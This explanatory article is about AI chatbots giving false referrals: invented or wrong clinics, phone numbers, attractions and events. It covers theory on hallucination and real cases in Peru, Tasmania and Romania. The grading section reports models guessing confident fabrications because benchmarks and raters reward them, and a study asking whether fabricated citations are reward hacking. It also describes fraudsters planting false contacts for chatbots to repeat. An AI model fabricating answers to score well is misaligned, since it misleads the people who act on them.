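# False referrals by AI systems: invented places, contacts and services that people act on

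## What a referral is and the ways it can be false

A false referral is an answer from an AI system that directs a person to a place, event, contact or service that does not exist or does not provide what the answer said it would. For example, a chatbot might name a walk-in clinic that has never existed, give a private home's phone number as a bank's customer-service line, or recommend a food bank that serves only people in the next county. Such answers can read exactly like correct ones, and the person finds out by going there, calling or writing.

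### How a chatbot comes to name a place

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text which pieces of text tend to follow which. To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to every piece that could come next, which may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. The software adds one of the likely pieces to the text and repeats the process. This process generates addresses and phone numbers in the same way as other text, without looking them up in a directory. After the words "you can reach the clinic on", a string of digits in the local format is likely to come next, whether or not the training text included that clinic's number.

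In many products, the software queries a search engine, a map service or a database before the model answers, and gives the model the resulting pages or records to draw on. Making the model base its answer on this material is called grounding.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "view" for the information that a model can observe when it answers. Two of the paper's constructed examples show that search can add to this view without preventing a false answer. In the first, the model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. It has no document to consult and names Haruki Murakami, but the winner was Jon Fosse. In the second, the model is asked for the capital of Freedonia. It answers "Freedstadt", even though it has a retrieved document which states that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real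 capital.

So a model with a good source in view can still write something that differs from it. It can also invent information that the source leaves out, such as a phone number for a clinic whose web page doesn't list one. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) has a separate set of questions that test whether a model fabricates a value missing from the supplied document.

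### Asking where to go

A referral is an output that directs a person to a particular place, event, contact or service so that they can use it. The term comes from a field that calls itself "information and referral", in which services such as 211 in the United States and Canada employ specialists to connect callers with shelters, food banks, legal aid and similar help. The field's membership body, then called the Alliance of Information and Referral Systems (AIRS), distinguished information from referral in its standards (AIRS, 2020). Under these standards, providing information means describing a service provider to someone who has asked for it directly, and the description can be as short as a name, a phone number and an address. A referral starts with a person who knows they have a problem and needs help working out what they need and who might provide it.

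People make both kinds of request to chatbots. "What is the number of the Elm Street clinic?" is a request for information in the professional sense, and "Where can I get this tooth seen to on a Sunday?" is a request for a referral. The definition above covers both because in either case the person ends up dialling a number, and if it is wrong, they don't reach the service.

Requests for a referral differ from ordinary factual questions in when they succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* describes a theory by the philosopher Lennart Åqvist on which "When does the meeting begin?" amounts to a command to bring it about that the asker knows when the meeting begins. Such a question succeeds once the asker knows. Someone with a toothache wants treatment, and knowing an address is only a step towards it. The same entry reports David Braun's broad view of what counts as an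 answer. Asked who Hong Oak Yun is, Braun accepts the reply that she is a person over three inches tall, because it gives information about her, however useless. Even if Braun is right about questions in general, a reply that useless would not count as a referral.

Philosophers of language also distinguish "mention-all" readings of a question, on which a proper answer lists every item, from "mention-some" readings, on which one item is enough. Requests for referrals are nearly always mention-some. The person with the toothache needs one dentist, and a complete list of the city's dentists would be a nuisance. An adequate answer can therefore contain a single name, but if that name is false, the person has nothing else in the answer to fall back on. AIRS recommended that human specialists give at least three referrals where practical, mainly to offer the caller a choice, and this also gives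 some protection against a false one.

*Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025) puts the link between questions and action into mathematical form. The person who asks has a decision problem with four parts:

- *W*, the states the world might be in
- *A*, the options the person can choose from
- *U*, a utility function, which gives a number to each pairing of a state with an option
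- *π*, a probability distribution for what the person believes about the states beforehand

The value of a decision problem is the utility a person can expect if they choose options according to their expected utility. A cooperative respondent infers the decision that probably lies behind a question, then judges a possible reply by how much it tells the asker about the world and how much it helps them decide. The first criterion matters more for an idle question about the height of a mountain, while the second is almost all that matters for "which pharmacy is open now?"

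Referrals fit this model with one adjustment. The model takes the set of options as given, but a person who asks for a referral is often asking what the options are. A false referral adds an option that the person cannot actually take.

The profession judges its own work the same way. Under the follow-up standard in the current edition of *Standards and Quality Indicators* (Inform USA, formerly AIRS, 2024), specialists contact people again to confirm whether their needs have been met and, if not, why, so a correct address alone does not make a referral successful.

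### False referrals and hallucinations

Most writing about wrong answers from chatbots uses the word "hallucination". *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), defines it as fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) adds that this text, which seems plausible, often comes with no sign that the model made it up.

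The "or" in these definitions causes trouble because a statement's truth doesn't depend on whether it matches its source. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries may count that as a hallucination, since it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies factual questions may not. Liu and colleagues therefore propose that researchers state their standard, which has two parts. A *reference world model*, *W*, specifies what is true (this *W* is unrelated to the one in the decision problem), and a *conflict policy*, *P*, specifies which source takes precedence when sources disagree. An output contains a hallucination with respect to *W* and *P* if at least one of its claims is false by that standard.

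A referral is correct if it matches the actual world on the day the person acts on it, regardless of what is on any web page.

A false referral does not have to be a hallucination. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells someone that a food bank on Mill Street gives out parcels on Tuesdays, but the food bank serves only residents of a district where the person does not live. The person still makes a wasted journey. A chatbot can also hallucinate and give a working referral, for example by getting a museum's founding date wrong but its address right.

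A false referral may also not count as a hallucination if the model hedges. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, classes a wrong answer as an error rather than a hallucination if the model expresses uncertainty, because the model has not presented the information as fact. But a hedged referral to a clinic that does not exist is still a false referral for anyone who follows it. The warning is useful because it may prompt them to call before they go.

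### Five kinds

A referral contains several claims, any of which can be false: that the place or service exists, that the address or number reaches it, that it is still running, and that it serves the person who asked. Inform USA's database standards separate these claims. A record has separate levels for the organization, the site and the service, and it carries the date of the last annual verification. The style guide must distinguish an organization's location from the area it covers.

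| Kind | What it is | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented referral | A language model made up the place, contact or service | No source independent of a language model ties the detail to the named party | A chatbot recommends "Harbour Street Dental" in a town that has never had a dentist of that name |
| Outdated referral | The referral was once correct | On some past date, the same referral would have worked | A chatbot sends a reader to a library branch that closed in 2023 |
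| Misassigned contact | A working number or address belongs to someone other than the named party | Somebody answers, and it is the wrong party | An "airline desk" number rings at a florist's |
| Out-of-area referral | The service is real but does not serve the place where the person is | The same referral would work today for a person somewhere else | A tenant in Ohio gets the number of an office that takes only Texas cases |
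| Planted contact | Someone put a false contact on the web to deceive, and an AI system repeats it | The detail traces back to a page that somebody wrote to mislead | A fraudster posts a "bank support" number on a forum, and a chatbot passes it on |

"Invented" and "planted" describe where a false detail came from. "Outdated", "misassigned" and "out of area" describe what keeps the person from getting the service. The same detail can therefore have a label from each group.

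Researchers who classify hallucinations make some of the same distinctions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* builds on a taxonomy that treats outdated knowledge and gaps in knowledge as separate causes, and tests the two with different questions. *HAD* (2025), which sets out a taxonomy for training detection models, distinguishes fabricated entities, which have no basis in the real world, from facts that the model recalled inaccurately. Alansari and Luqman illustrate a similar contrast with two wrong answers, one that the capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah and one that a Sarah Collins travelled to Mars in 2022. The first can be corrected by replacing Jeddah with Riyadh, but no other name would correct the second, because nobody has travelled to Mars.

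A referral counts as invented if the clinic is made up or if the clinic is real but its phone number is made up. A caller with a made-up number for a real clinic can look for the right one, but a caller referred to a made-up clinic may spend some time looking for a place that doesn't exist.

A misassigned contact is easier to check for than an invented place, because one phone call settles the question. To show that a model invented a place, somebody has to search for records of it and find none, and even then some doubt remains if the name could be that of a small business or an old local name.

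The five kinds do not cover every false referral. A chatbot might copy a phone number that a clerk mistyped in a directory. The number never worked, but no model invented it and nobody meant to deceive. A chatbot might also send a fifty-year-old man to a youth shelter, which turns him away. Inform USA uses the term "phantom services" for services that an organization says it offers but may lack the resources to sustain, and tells its database staff not to index them. An AI system that refers someone to a phantom service has accurately repeated the provider's own description. All of these are false referrals, since the definition covers any cause, but none of them needs its own label here.

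### Hard cases

When a customer asks a chatbot for the helpline number of a company that has no phone line, the question contains what philosophers call a false presupposition, namely that the helpline exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a question with a false presupposition has no true direct answer, only a corrective one that denies the presupposition. Any number the chatbot gives as the company's helpline is therefore wrong. The referral is invented if the model made up the number, and planted if a fraudster had posted the number under the company's name.

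When a customer asks for the phone number of a company that has no phone line, the helpful reply is that there isn't one. If the model instead says "I don't know the number", it is abstaining, which means declining to give a detail it is not sure of. That would do less damage than a false number, but it leaves the customer looking for something that does not exist. Inform USA's database rules address the same problem. Where a field does not apply to a service, staff should write "none" or "not applicable" whenever possible, so that readers can tell whether the service lacks something or the information is missing from the database.

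A referral to a festival that takes place most summers but skips this one counts as "outdated", because it would have worked last year. The festival has not closed and may return next year, but that doesn't help a visitor who needs an event on a particular date. If the chatbot supplies dates for this year by shifting last year's forward, those dates are invented, even though the festival is real, because they were never right. The classification therefore depends on which detail failed.

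A made-up phone number that happens to belong to a stranger is both invented and misassigned. The number is useless to the caller whether or not it connects, but if it does, a stranger also has to answer the calls. Restricting "misassigned" to numbers the system copied from somewhere would avoid the overlap, but it would hide the effect on the stranger.

An invented attraction on a web page is harder to classify. Euronews (2026) reported that an AI-generated article on an Australian tour operator's website had sent tourists to look for hot springs at Weldborough in Tasmania, where there have never been any. Suppose that a chatbot with web search had found the article before the operator deleted it, and had recommended the springs to somebody else. The chatbot would have made nothing up, since its answer would have matched the page. "Planted" does not fit either, unless the operator knew that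 the springs did not exist and meant to mislead. The best label is still "invented", because a different language model had made up the springs when it wrote the article. The test in the table therefore requires a source independent of any language model, since a page written by a model cannot confirm a model's claim. This may be hard to apply in practice, because site owners seldom disclose how they produced their pages. Even in this case, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1409* describes the article only as "purportedly" AI-generated.

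A referral can be dangerous without being false. For example, a beginner asks for a day hike, and a chatbot names a mountain route with exposed ladders. The route exists, starts where the chatbot said it does, and is open to beginners. The chatbot has given bad advice, possibly very bad advice, but the referral is not false because the beginner will find the route it named.

Whether a referral is out of area also depends on who is asking, but the service decides which places it accepts people from, and a database can store that rule. Deciding whether a trail is too hard for a given hiker takes a judgement about fitness, experience and the weather, which can't be made from a record of the trail alone.

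A better objection comes from the professional definition in Inform USA's glossary, where referrals are organizations or programs that "meet the assessed needs of the individual". By that standard, an unsuitable one has failed as a referral. This makes sense for a trained specialist who has just assessed someone's needs. Applied to chatbots, it would count every poor recommendation as a failed referral, even one for a dull restaurant, and nobody could check a referral without first deciding what would have been good for the person.

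But the wording of the answer matters. If the chatbot had called the route an easy family walk, the referral would have been false, because no such walk exists there.

### Why the kind matters

An answer often contains several details, and some can be wrong while others are right. A chatbot may name a real clinic but give an address the clinic left two years ago and an invented phone number. Counting this only as "one wrong answer" wouldn't show which details were wrong or how, so it wouldn't be clear what to fix.

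To avoid giving an invented detail, the model can withhold it or the software can look it up. Neither remedy helps much with an outdated referral if the lookup returns an old page. Dates help with outdated referrals because a system can use them to choose a recent record. Inform USA expects a yearly check of every record and a process for adding changes between checks.

The most obvious check, whether the number works, doesn't catch a misassigned contact, because the number does work. Somebody has to compare it with the number the named party publishes. Even that comparison doesn't catch an out-of-area referral, because the number and address are both correct. The system has to find out where the person is and check whether the service covers that area.

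When a detail is false in two ways, one remedy sometimes fixes both. A phone number the model invents may belong to a stranger, and if the model withholds it, nobody calls the stranger by mistake. A closed clinic's old number that now belongs to a household is both outdated and misassigned, and retiring the old record fixes both problems.

A planted contact is usually misassigned as well, since a person who calls the number expecting their bank reaches the fraudster. Comparing the number with the one on the bank's own website would catch the error. Training a model to withhold what it is unsure of may not catch it, because the model has a source for the number. Looking the number up can make matters worse if the search returns the fraudster's page. Similarly, a chatbot that searched for the Weldborough springs before the article came down could have found a page recommending a visit.

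## Why language models make up addresses and phone numbers

When a chatbot answers without searching, any phone number it gives comes from what its language model learned in training. A model trained on enough English can form the plural of a word it has rarely seen, because English plurals mostly follow rules. A clinic's phone number follows no such rule, so a model that had learned the number of every other clinic in town could still infer little beyond the area code.

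Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguished arbitrary facts like addresses and phone numbers from systematic ones. They saw no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about systematic facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the difference with photos of pets. An algorithm can learn to distinguish cats from dogs using millions of labelled photos, but no algorithm could learn to predict a pet's birthday from its photo.

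### The singleton bound

Developers first train a language model to predict text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. In post-training, they adjust the base model so that it answers questions and follows instructions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved that pretraining leads to errors on arbitrary facts even if every statement in the training text is true.

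Kalai and colleagues' proof starts from a simpler task, deciding whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can do this crudely by accepting answers it gives more than a certain probability. They showed that a model's error rate when generating answers is at least about twice its error rate when judging them this way, less some corrections. If a clinic's number never appeared in the training text, the model cannot tell the right number from wrong ones, so it will also generate wrong ones.

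Alan Turing devised a method that can help estimate how often a question will concern a clinic like that. The chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to see more new ones. Kalai and colleagues call a question a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once. The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of singletons divided by *N*, the number of training examples.

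Suppose the training text contains 1,000 mentions of clinics' phone numbers, and 200 of these are the only mention of that clinic's number. The singleton rate is then 20%. This is an estimate of how often a question will be about a clinic whose number the model has never seen, so a base model should give a wrong number at least about 20% of the time. The errors need not be about the 200 clinics mentioned once, because the model may have memorised their numbers.

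The calculation divides the number of clinics mentioned once by the total number of mentions, rather than by the number of clinics. If 200 of 1,000 clinics have their number mentioned once and the other 800 have it mentioned five times, there are 4,200 mentions and the singleton rate is just under 5%. Dividing by the number of clinics would give 20%. The calculation uses mentions because the theorem assumes that people ask about each clinic about as often as the training text mentions it. Someone who picked clinics at random from a complete register would ask about obscure ones more often, and would probably get more wrong numbers.

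The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

err ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *err* is the model's error rate, and |*E*| is the number of plausible wrong answers to a question (or the smallest such number, if it varies between questions). For a birthday, |*E*| is 364. For a phone number with only the last four digits in doubt, it is 9,999, so the second term is tiny.

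The third term matters more. With 1,000 training examples it is about 2.4, which makes the bound meaningless, so the example above only illustrates the idea. The term falls to about 0.12 with a million examples and about 0.015 with 100 million.

The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, *δ* compares the total probability the model gives to its more likely answers with their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

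The theorem assumes that each correct answer is drawn at random, independently of the others, and that there is only one way to write it. Real phone numbers break both assumptions. Neighbours share area codes, which makes the first digits easier to predict, and people write the same number with or without spaces and country codes. Kalai and colleagues expect varied formats and mistakes in the training text to raise error rates.

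The theorem counts "I don't know" as a valid answer, so a model that always gave it would never err. But it would be badly calibrated, because the training text usually contains a specific answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know" more often than that answer appears in its training text.

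The bound is also only a minimum. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2026, points out that models have often made up references, even though books and articles tend to be mentioned in many places and few references should therefore be singletons. It suggests that a neural network may store such details less reliably than a database does. A model could likewise make up a bank's main phone number, even though the real one appears on thousands of pages.

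The *Nature* paper reports that later experiments largely support the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination. In one, Miao and Kearns (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025) deliberately made a model less calibrated by concentrating its probability on facts it had learned well, and it hallucinated less, as the theory predicts.

More training text would help with the clinics it covers, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that in their framework more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination as long as the model "innovates", meaning that it tends to produce statements absent from its training data. They assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is unrealistic for most facts but fits the last digits of a phone number rather well.

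### Why digits are unforgiving

Someone looking for the "Harbour Street Clinic" will probably still find it if a chatbot writes "Harbor", but a phone number with one wrong digit won't reach the clinic. Ordinary phone numbers have no check digit to reveal the mistake.

A small chance of error in each digit of a phone number makes a much larger chance of error in the whole number. If a model gets each of ten digits right with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it gets the whole number right with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 0.99 per digit, it gets the whole number right about 90% of the time.

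Treating the digits as independent is a simplification. The area code is easier to get right than the rest because it follows from the town. If the model always gets the first six digits right and has a 90% chance of getting each of the last four right, it gets the whole number right about 66% of the time. If it has no information about the last four, its chance is one in 10,000.

Memorisation also makes the digits in a phone number right or wrong together. If a model has memorised 90% of a set of ten-digit numbers and picks every digit of the rest at random, it gets about 91% of individual digits right and about 90% of whole numbers right. If each digit were right or wrong independently, the same digit accuracy would make only 39% of whole numbers right. A model's accuracy on single digits is therefore a poor predictor of how many callers will get through.

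An error in a street address is a little easier to recover from than one in a phone number. A person sent to number 14 instead of number 16 will probably see the clinic next door, though a wrong street name can send them across town.

### Blended names and memorised numbers

Names of places and events often combine reusable parts. Jung and Gonen (2026) used this in *PhantomBench* to create more than 60,000 terms and names for things that do not exist. They made the names by splitting real ones into a common pattern, such as "International Music Competition", and a more specific part, such as "Geneva", and then recombining the pieces into names such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival".

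Two fluent English speakers rated the made-up names about as plausible as the names of rare real things, but less specific. The researchers, rather than a language model, blended these names from real parts, so the ratings show only how easy it is to make a convincing false name that way. A language model has the same parts available. If its training data includes many dental practices and many businesses on Harbour Street, "Harbour Street Dental" is likely text whether or not the practice exists.

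*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a theory that accounts for this sort of blend. On this theory, a model hallucinates when strong but misleading associations in its training outweigh the correct ones. For example, a small clinic's name may be only weakly associated with its real address and much more strongly associated with the street where most of the town's clinics are.

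Some details are easier for a language model to make up than others. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four small models about invented subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 types of fact. When asked which country the invented "Tedoso Hall" is in, one model answered "United States".

For each type of fact, Lu and colleagues measured how well a single simple formula could convert a model's internal representation of a subject, such as a landmark, into its representation of the answer, such as the landmark's country. The formula worked well for a landmark's country and less well for a company's chief executive. Models invented answers instead of declining more often for the types of fact where the formula worked better, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84 across the four models.

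The authors stress that this correlation does not establish the mechanism. If their proposed mechanism is right, a model should easily supply the area code for an invented clinic, since the code depends on the town. The remaining digits are not related to the clinic's name in this way, so the model might be more likely to decline to give them. But a model generates a number from left to right, and once it has written the area code, the most likely continuation is more digits.

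A model can also reproduce a real phone number it has memorised. Web pages contain many private people's numbers, for example in classified advertisements and club newsletters. If the model gives one of these numbers under another name, the result is a misassigned contact. The answer is correct if the number belongs to the person named, though it may invade their privacy.

Suppose a parish newsletter prints a plumber's mobile number just below a notice about the village surgery. A language model trained on the newsletter may learn the digits well but only weakly learn that they belong to the plumber. If a patient asks for the surgery's number, the model might produce the first few digits of the plumber's, and the rest of that number is then the most likely continuation. The patient then rings the plumber. A memorised number is more likely to be in use than a random one, which often reaches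 nobody.

### Questions that assume the service exists

A model can also invent details when a question assumes something false, as when a user asks for the number of a helpline that does not exist. In ordinary text, a request for a number is usually followed by one, because people seldom publish a question about a service together with the reply that there isn't one. A model trained on such text will tend to supply a number too.

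Jung and Gonen tested how much the wording of a question affects hallucination. They asked six models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) about terms and names they had invented. Some questions asked whether the thing existed, and others asked what it meant or referred to, which takes its existence for granted. They counted any reply that didn't abstain as a hallucination. The models hallucinated on 16.2% of the questions about existence and 33.4% of those about meaning.

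A model may deny that something exists when asked directly, then describe it when asked a different question. Someone who doubts a referral could ask "Does this clinic exist?" before asking for its number, although even then the models were wrong about one time in six.

The models also differed widely, with Gemma 3 hallucinating on 73.3% of questions overall and Llama 3.1 on 7.3%. Part of this difference is due to general caution, because the models that most often declined to answer questions about invented things also tended to decline more questions about real ones. Such a model would make up fewer helpline numbers but also withhold some real ones.

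### Places with little written about them

The contact details of a large city hospital appear on many web pages, while those of a village clinic may appear on one or none. Details that appear only once in the training data, or not at all, should therefore be more common for small places, and models should make more errors about those places.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured how models' accuracy changes with the prominence of the subject. Models answered a one-sentence question about who or what each subject was. The subjects were Polish cities, athletes, writers and musicians, sorted into ten groups by how often people viewed their Polish Wikipedia pages. Bielik-11B, a model developed for Polish, was right 6% of the time for the least-viewed group and 68% for the most-viewed.

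Qwen3-14B, a multilingual model of similar size, was right only 16% of the time even for the most-viewed group, and it answered confidently throughout. A model's accuracy on well-known places therefore depends on how much local-language text it was trained on as well as on its size. Everything in the study had a Wikipedia page, and most clinics and food banks don't, so even the least-viewed group was better documented than many of the places people ask chatbots to find.

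Jung and Gonen also found that models treat rare things much as they treat things that don't exist. A model may therefore have trouble telling a real but obscure clinic in a small town from an invented one, though this would have to be measured for each town.

### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise make up a number. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess therefore has a higher expected score than an abstention, however unlikely it is to be right. A model that guesses the last four digits of a phone number gains an average of 0.0001 points, even though 9,999 of every 10,000 such guesses would give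 the caller a wrong number.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers simply as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

The *Nature* paper compares two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered the questions once as written and once with an instruction to always give its best guess.

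| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. The instruction made GPT-5-mini behave much like o4-mini. Its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points, which is nearly ten extra errors for every extra correct answer. The two models seem to have about the same knowledge and differ mainly in how they respond when they are unsure.

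The paper also tested a safeguard on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered accuracy, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard, even though it could improve a model's score under a rule that penalised wrong answers.

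Human ratings of answers can create a similar incentive. Developers often post-train models on these ratings, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A rater who doesn't check a phone number can't tell whether it is real.

This gives developers a reason to build models that guess, but it doesn't prove that grading caused any particular model to guess. Most of the ten benchmarks test mathematics, science, reasoning or programming, so for grading to explain guesses about clinics, the habit of guessing would also have to carry over from those subjects.

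*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) looked for more direct evidence in citations, which models also make up. It compared base models with their post-trained versions on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The post-trained models fabricated citations at a rate of 56.7%, against 4.8% for the base models. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but generally not in base models.

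Naboulsi then trained a simple program to rate answers by the surface features of their citations, without checking whether the cited works existed. It rated the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

These results fit the idea that training rewards fabrication. But if incentives were the main cause, post-training should have increased fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. Naboulsi concludes that reward is a possible but unproven cause, since models that had only learned to follow instructions would also supply citations on request. Likewise, a model trained to be helpful may give a phone number just because someone asked for one. To settle the question, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes with it.

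### Whether a model can tell that it does not know

The argument about grading assumes that a model has some internal sign of uncertainty that better training could use. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) deny this in *Incentives or Ontology?*, a reply to Kalai and colleagues. They argue that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, represent only statistical associations between pieces of text. In their view, such a network has to produce some continuation and cannot detect that it lacks a fact, so changing the incentives would alter its style without removing the cause of the made-up details.

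Their evidence comes from the Licensing Oracle, a system they built that checks a model's claims against a structured database and makes the model abstain if a claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests. This is a good argument for checking phone numbers against a directory, but it doesn't show that a model has no internal signal that a claim may be false. A model that has to produce text can also abstain by writing "I don't know".

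Brzezinka's study examined the internal activity of twelve models from four families just after they had read a question and before they began to answer. In every family, a simple classifier could use this activity to distinguish real people and places from invented ones.

Of the twelve models, only Gemma-4-12B normally refused to answer when it was unsure. Brzezinka changed the model's internal activity along the direction that corresponded to familiarity. Shifting it one way raised refusals about well-known subjects from 24% to 100%, and shifting it the other way cut refusals about unknown subjects from 73% to zero, so this familiarity signal affects whether the model answers. The other models had a similar signal but did not use it to decide when to refuse, which suggests that training could make better use of it.

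This is strong evidence that models can represent not knowing something. However, the signal reflects how familiar the model is with the subject of the question, and Brzezinka's earlier work found that it is a much weaker predictor of whether the answer will be correct. It could help a model avoid describing a clinic that doesn't exist, but it may not stop the model from making up a famous hospital's phone number, because the hospital would seem familiar even if the model had never learned the number.

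## Places and events that were not there

A made-up place can sound real enough for people to pay for transport to it. In 2025 and 2026, news outlets reported three cases in which false information reached people in different ways. In Peru, a chatbot told two tourists about a canyon that does not exist. In Tasmania, people read about nonexistent hot springs in an AI-written article on a tour operator's website. In Romania, travel agencies advertised a festival that was not taking place, and ChatGPT then told people that it was, probably because it had found the adverts or a listing from an earlier year.

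Who can catch an error depends on how it reaches people. Only the chatbot's developer had a chance to prevent the description of the canyon before the tourists read it. The tour operator could have checked its article before publishing it, and the travel agencies could have phoned the village.

### A canyon in Peru

Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, a local guide in the Andes, stopped two tourists after overhearing that they were on their way to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay". They showed him a screenshot of the chatbot's description, which he found confident and full of vivid adjectives. Gongora Meza told the BBC that there is no such canyon. ZME Science's *Why trusting AI to plan your vacation could be a total disaster* quotes him as saying that the name combines two places that have no relation to the description. Language models can easily produce blends like this.

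The real Humantay is a lake near the Salkantay mountain, at about 4,200 metres. *Laguna Humantay*, a brochure from the local operator TreXperience, describes a guided day tour that includes oxygen, a first-aid kit and a satellite phone. The two tourists had no guide and had paid nearly $160 for transport to a rural road. Gongora Meza warned, in a remark Futurism also quotes, that someone who trusts such a description can end up at 4,000 metres without oxygen or a phone signal. These tourists lost only their money, because he happened to overhear them.

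These reports all rely on Gongora Meza's account to the BBC. The chatbot probably made up the canyon, since the name and description match no real place, but only the conversation could show whether the chatbot had copied them from a web page.

A chatbot can also send people to a real place at the wrong time. In *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring*, Saueurs mentions two travellers who used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike up a mountain in Japan. They intended to come down by ropeway, but ChatGPT had given them the wrong operating hours, and they were stuck at the top in the dark. This was also a false referral, though checking that the mountain and the ropeway existed would not have caught the error.

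### Hot springs in Tasmania

The article about the Weldborough springs appeared in July 2025 on Tasmania Tours, a website run by a small company in New South Wales. Its title referred to the seven best hot spring experiences in Tasmania for 2026. Ralphs (2026), in *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*, reports that the article called the Weldborough springs a "tranquil haven" and a favourite among hikers. The list also included the thermal springs at Hastings Caves, which are real, so a reader who looked up that entry would have had more reason to trust the others. Another entry, Liaweenee, might have made a careful reader suspicious, because the article described it as the coldest place in Australia.

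Kristy Probert, who owns the hotel in Weldborough, started getting calls about the springs in September, a couple at first and later about five a day. At least two or three people a day were also turning up at the hotel. One group of 24 drivers from the Australian mainland had made a detour to see the springs, and Probert offered them free beer all night if they found any. The local river is so cold that people prospecting there for sapphires and tin wear wetsuits.

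The company had outsourced its marketing to a third party that used AI. The company's owner said a small firm could not write enough new material to compete with larger ones. According to The New Daily (2026), he also said the AI content was sometimes very good and sometimes completely wrong. Partly for that reason, he normally read each post before publication, but this one went up while he was abroad.

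Visitors lost time and fuel, and Probert had to deal with their questions. The tour company seems to have suffered most. It told CNN that the online hate and the damage to its reputation had been "absolutely soul-destroying".

This is the best documented of the three cases. CNN saw screenshots of the deleted article, the company admitted the mistake, and Probert met the visitors herself. She told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, as quoted by We Are Explorers, that she found the article when she looked into why people kept asking about the springs. Some visitors may have heard of the springs from a chatbot that had found the article, but the article alone is enough to explain the visits.

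A false web page can mislead far more people than a single chatbot answer. The answer reaches the person who asked, and someone else who asks may get a different one. The article showed the same springs to every reader for about six months. But a page is easier to correct, because deleting it removes the error for all its future readers.

### A festival in Romania

Jurilovca, a village in the Danube Delta, is known for a festival of fish soup made in the style of the Lipovans, a Russian-speaking minority. According to Adevărul's *Peste 10 autocare cu turiști au ajuns la Jurilovca pentru un festival* (2026), the council suspended the festival in 2025 because of budget cuts and did not organise one in 2026 either. On the first weekend of September 2026, more than ten coaches arrived for it anyway, along with many people in their own cars.

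The false information started with travel agencies. Sîrbu (2026), in *Sute de turiști, induși în eroare de AI*, reports that agencies had advertised trips to the festival on social media since the beginning of the summer. Their dates ranged from the end of August to the middle of September, and none of the agencies had contacted the council. When the council asked them to withdraw the offers, some apologised and others dropped the trips without explanation. A few insisted that the festival was on, citing the internet. Népszava's *Bekamuzott a ChatGPT egy halászléfesztivált Dobrudzsában, tömegek utaztak oda hiába* (2026) adds that some agencies also cited AI.

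Many of the visitors said they had checked with ChatGPT, which had given the festival's dates as 4 and 5 September. The council then asked ChatGPT and got the same answer.

Népszava suggests that the agencies' adverts misled ChatGPT. This would explain why different people got the same dates, since invented dates are more likely to vary between conversations. A listing from an earlier year could have had a similar effect. Only the full answers, with any links they contained, would show where the dates came from.

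If ChatGPT relied on an old listing, the referral was outdated, and its dates may have been invented. If it repeated an agency's advert, none of the five labels fits well, not even "planted", because the agencies that apologised may not have checked.

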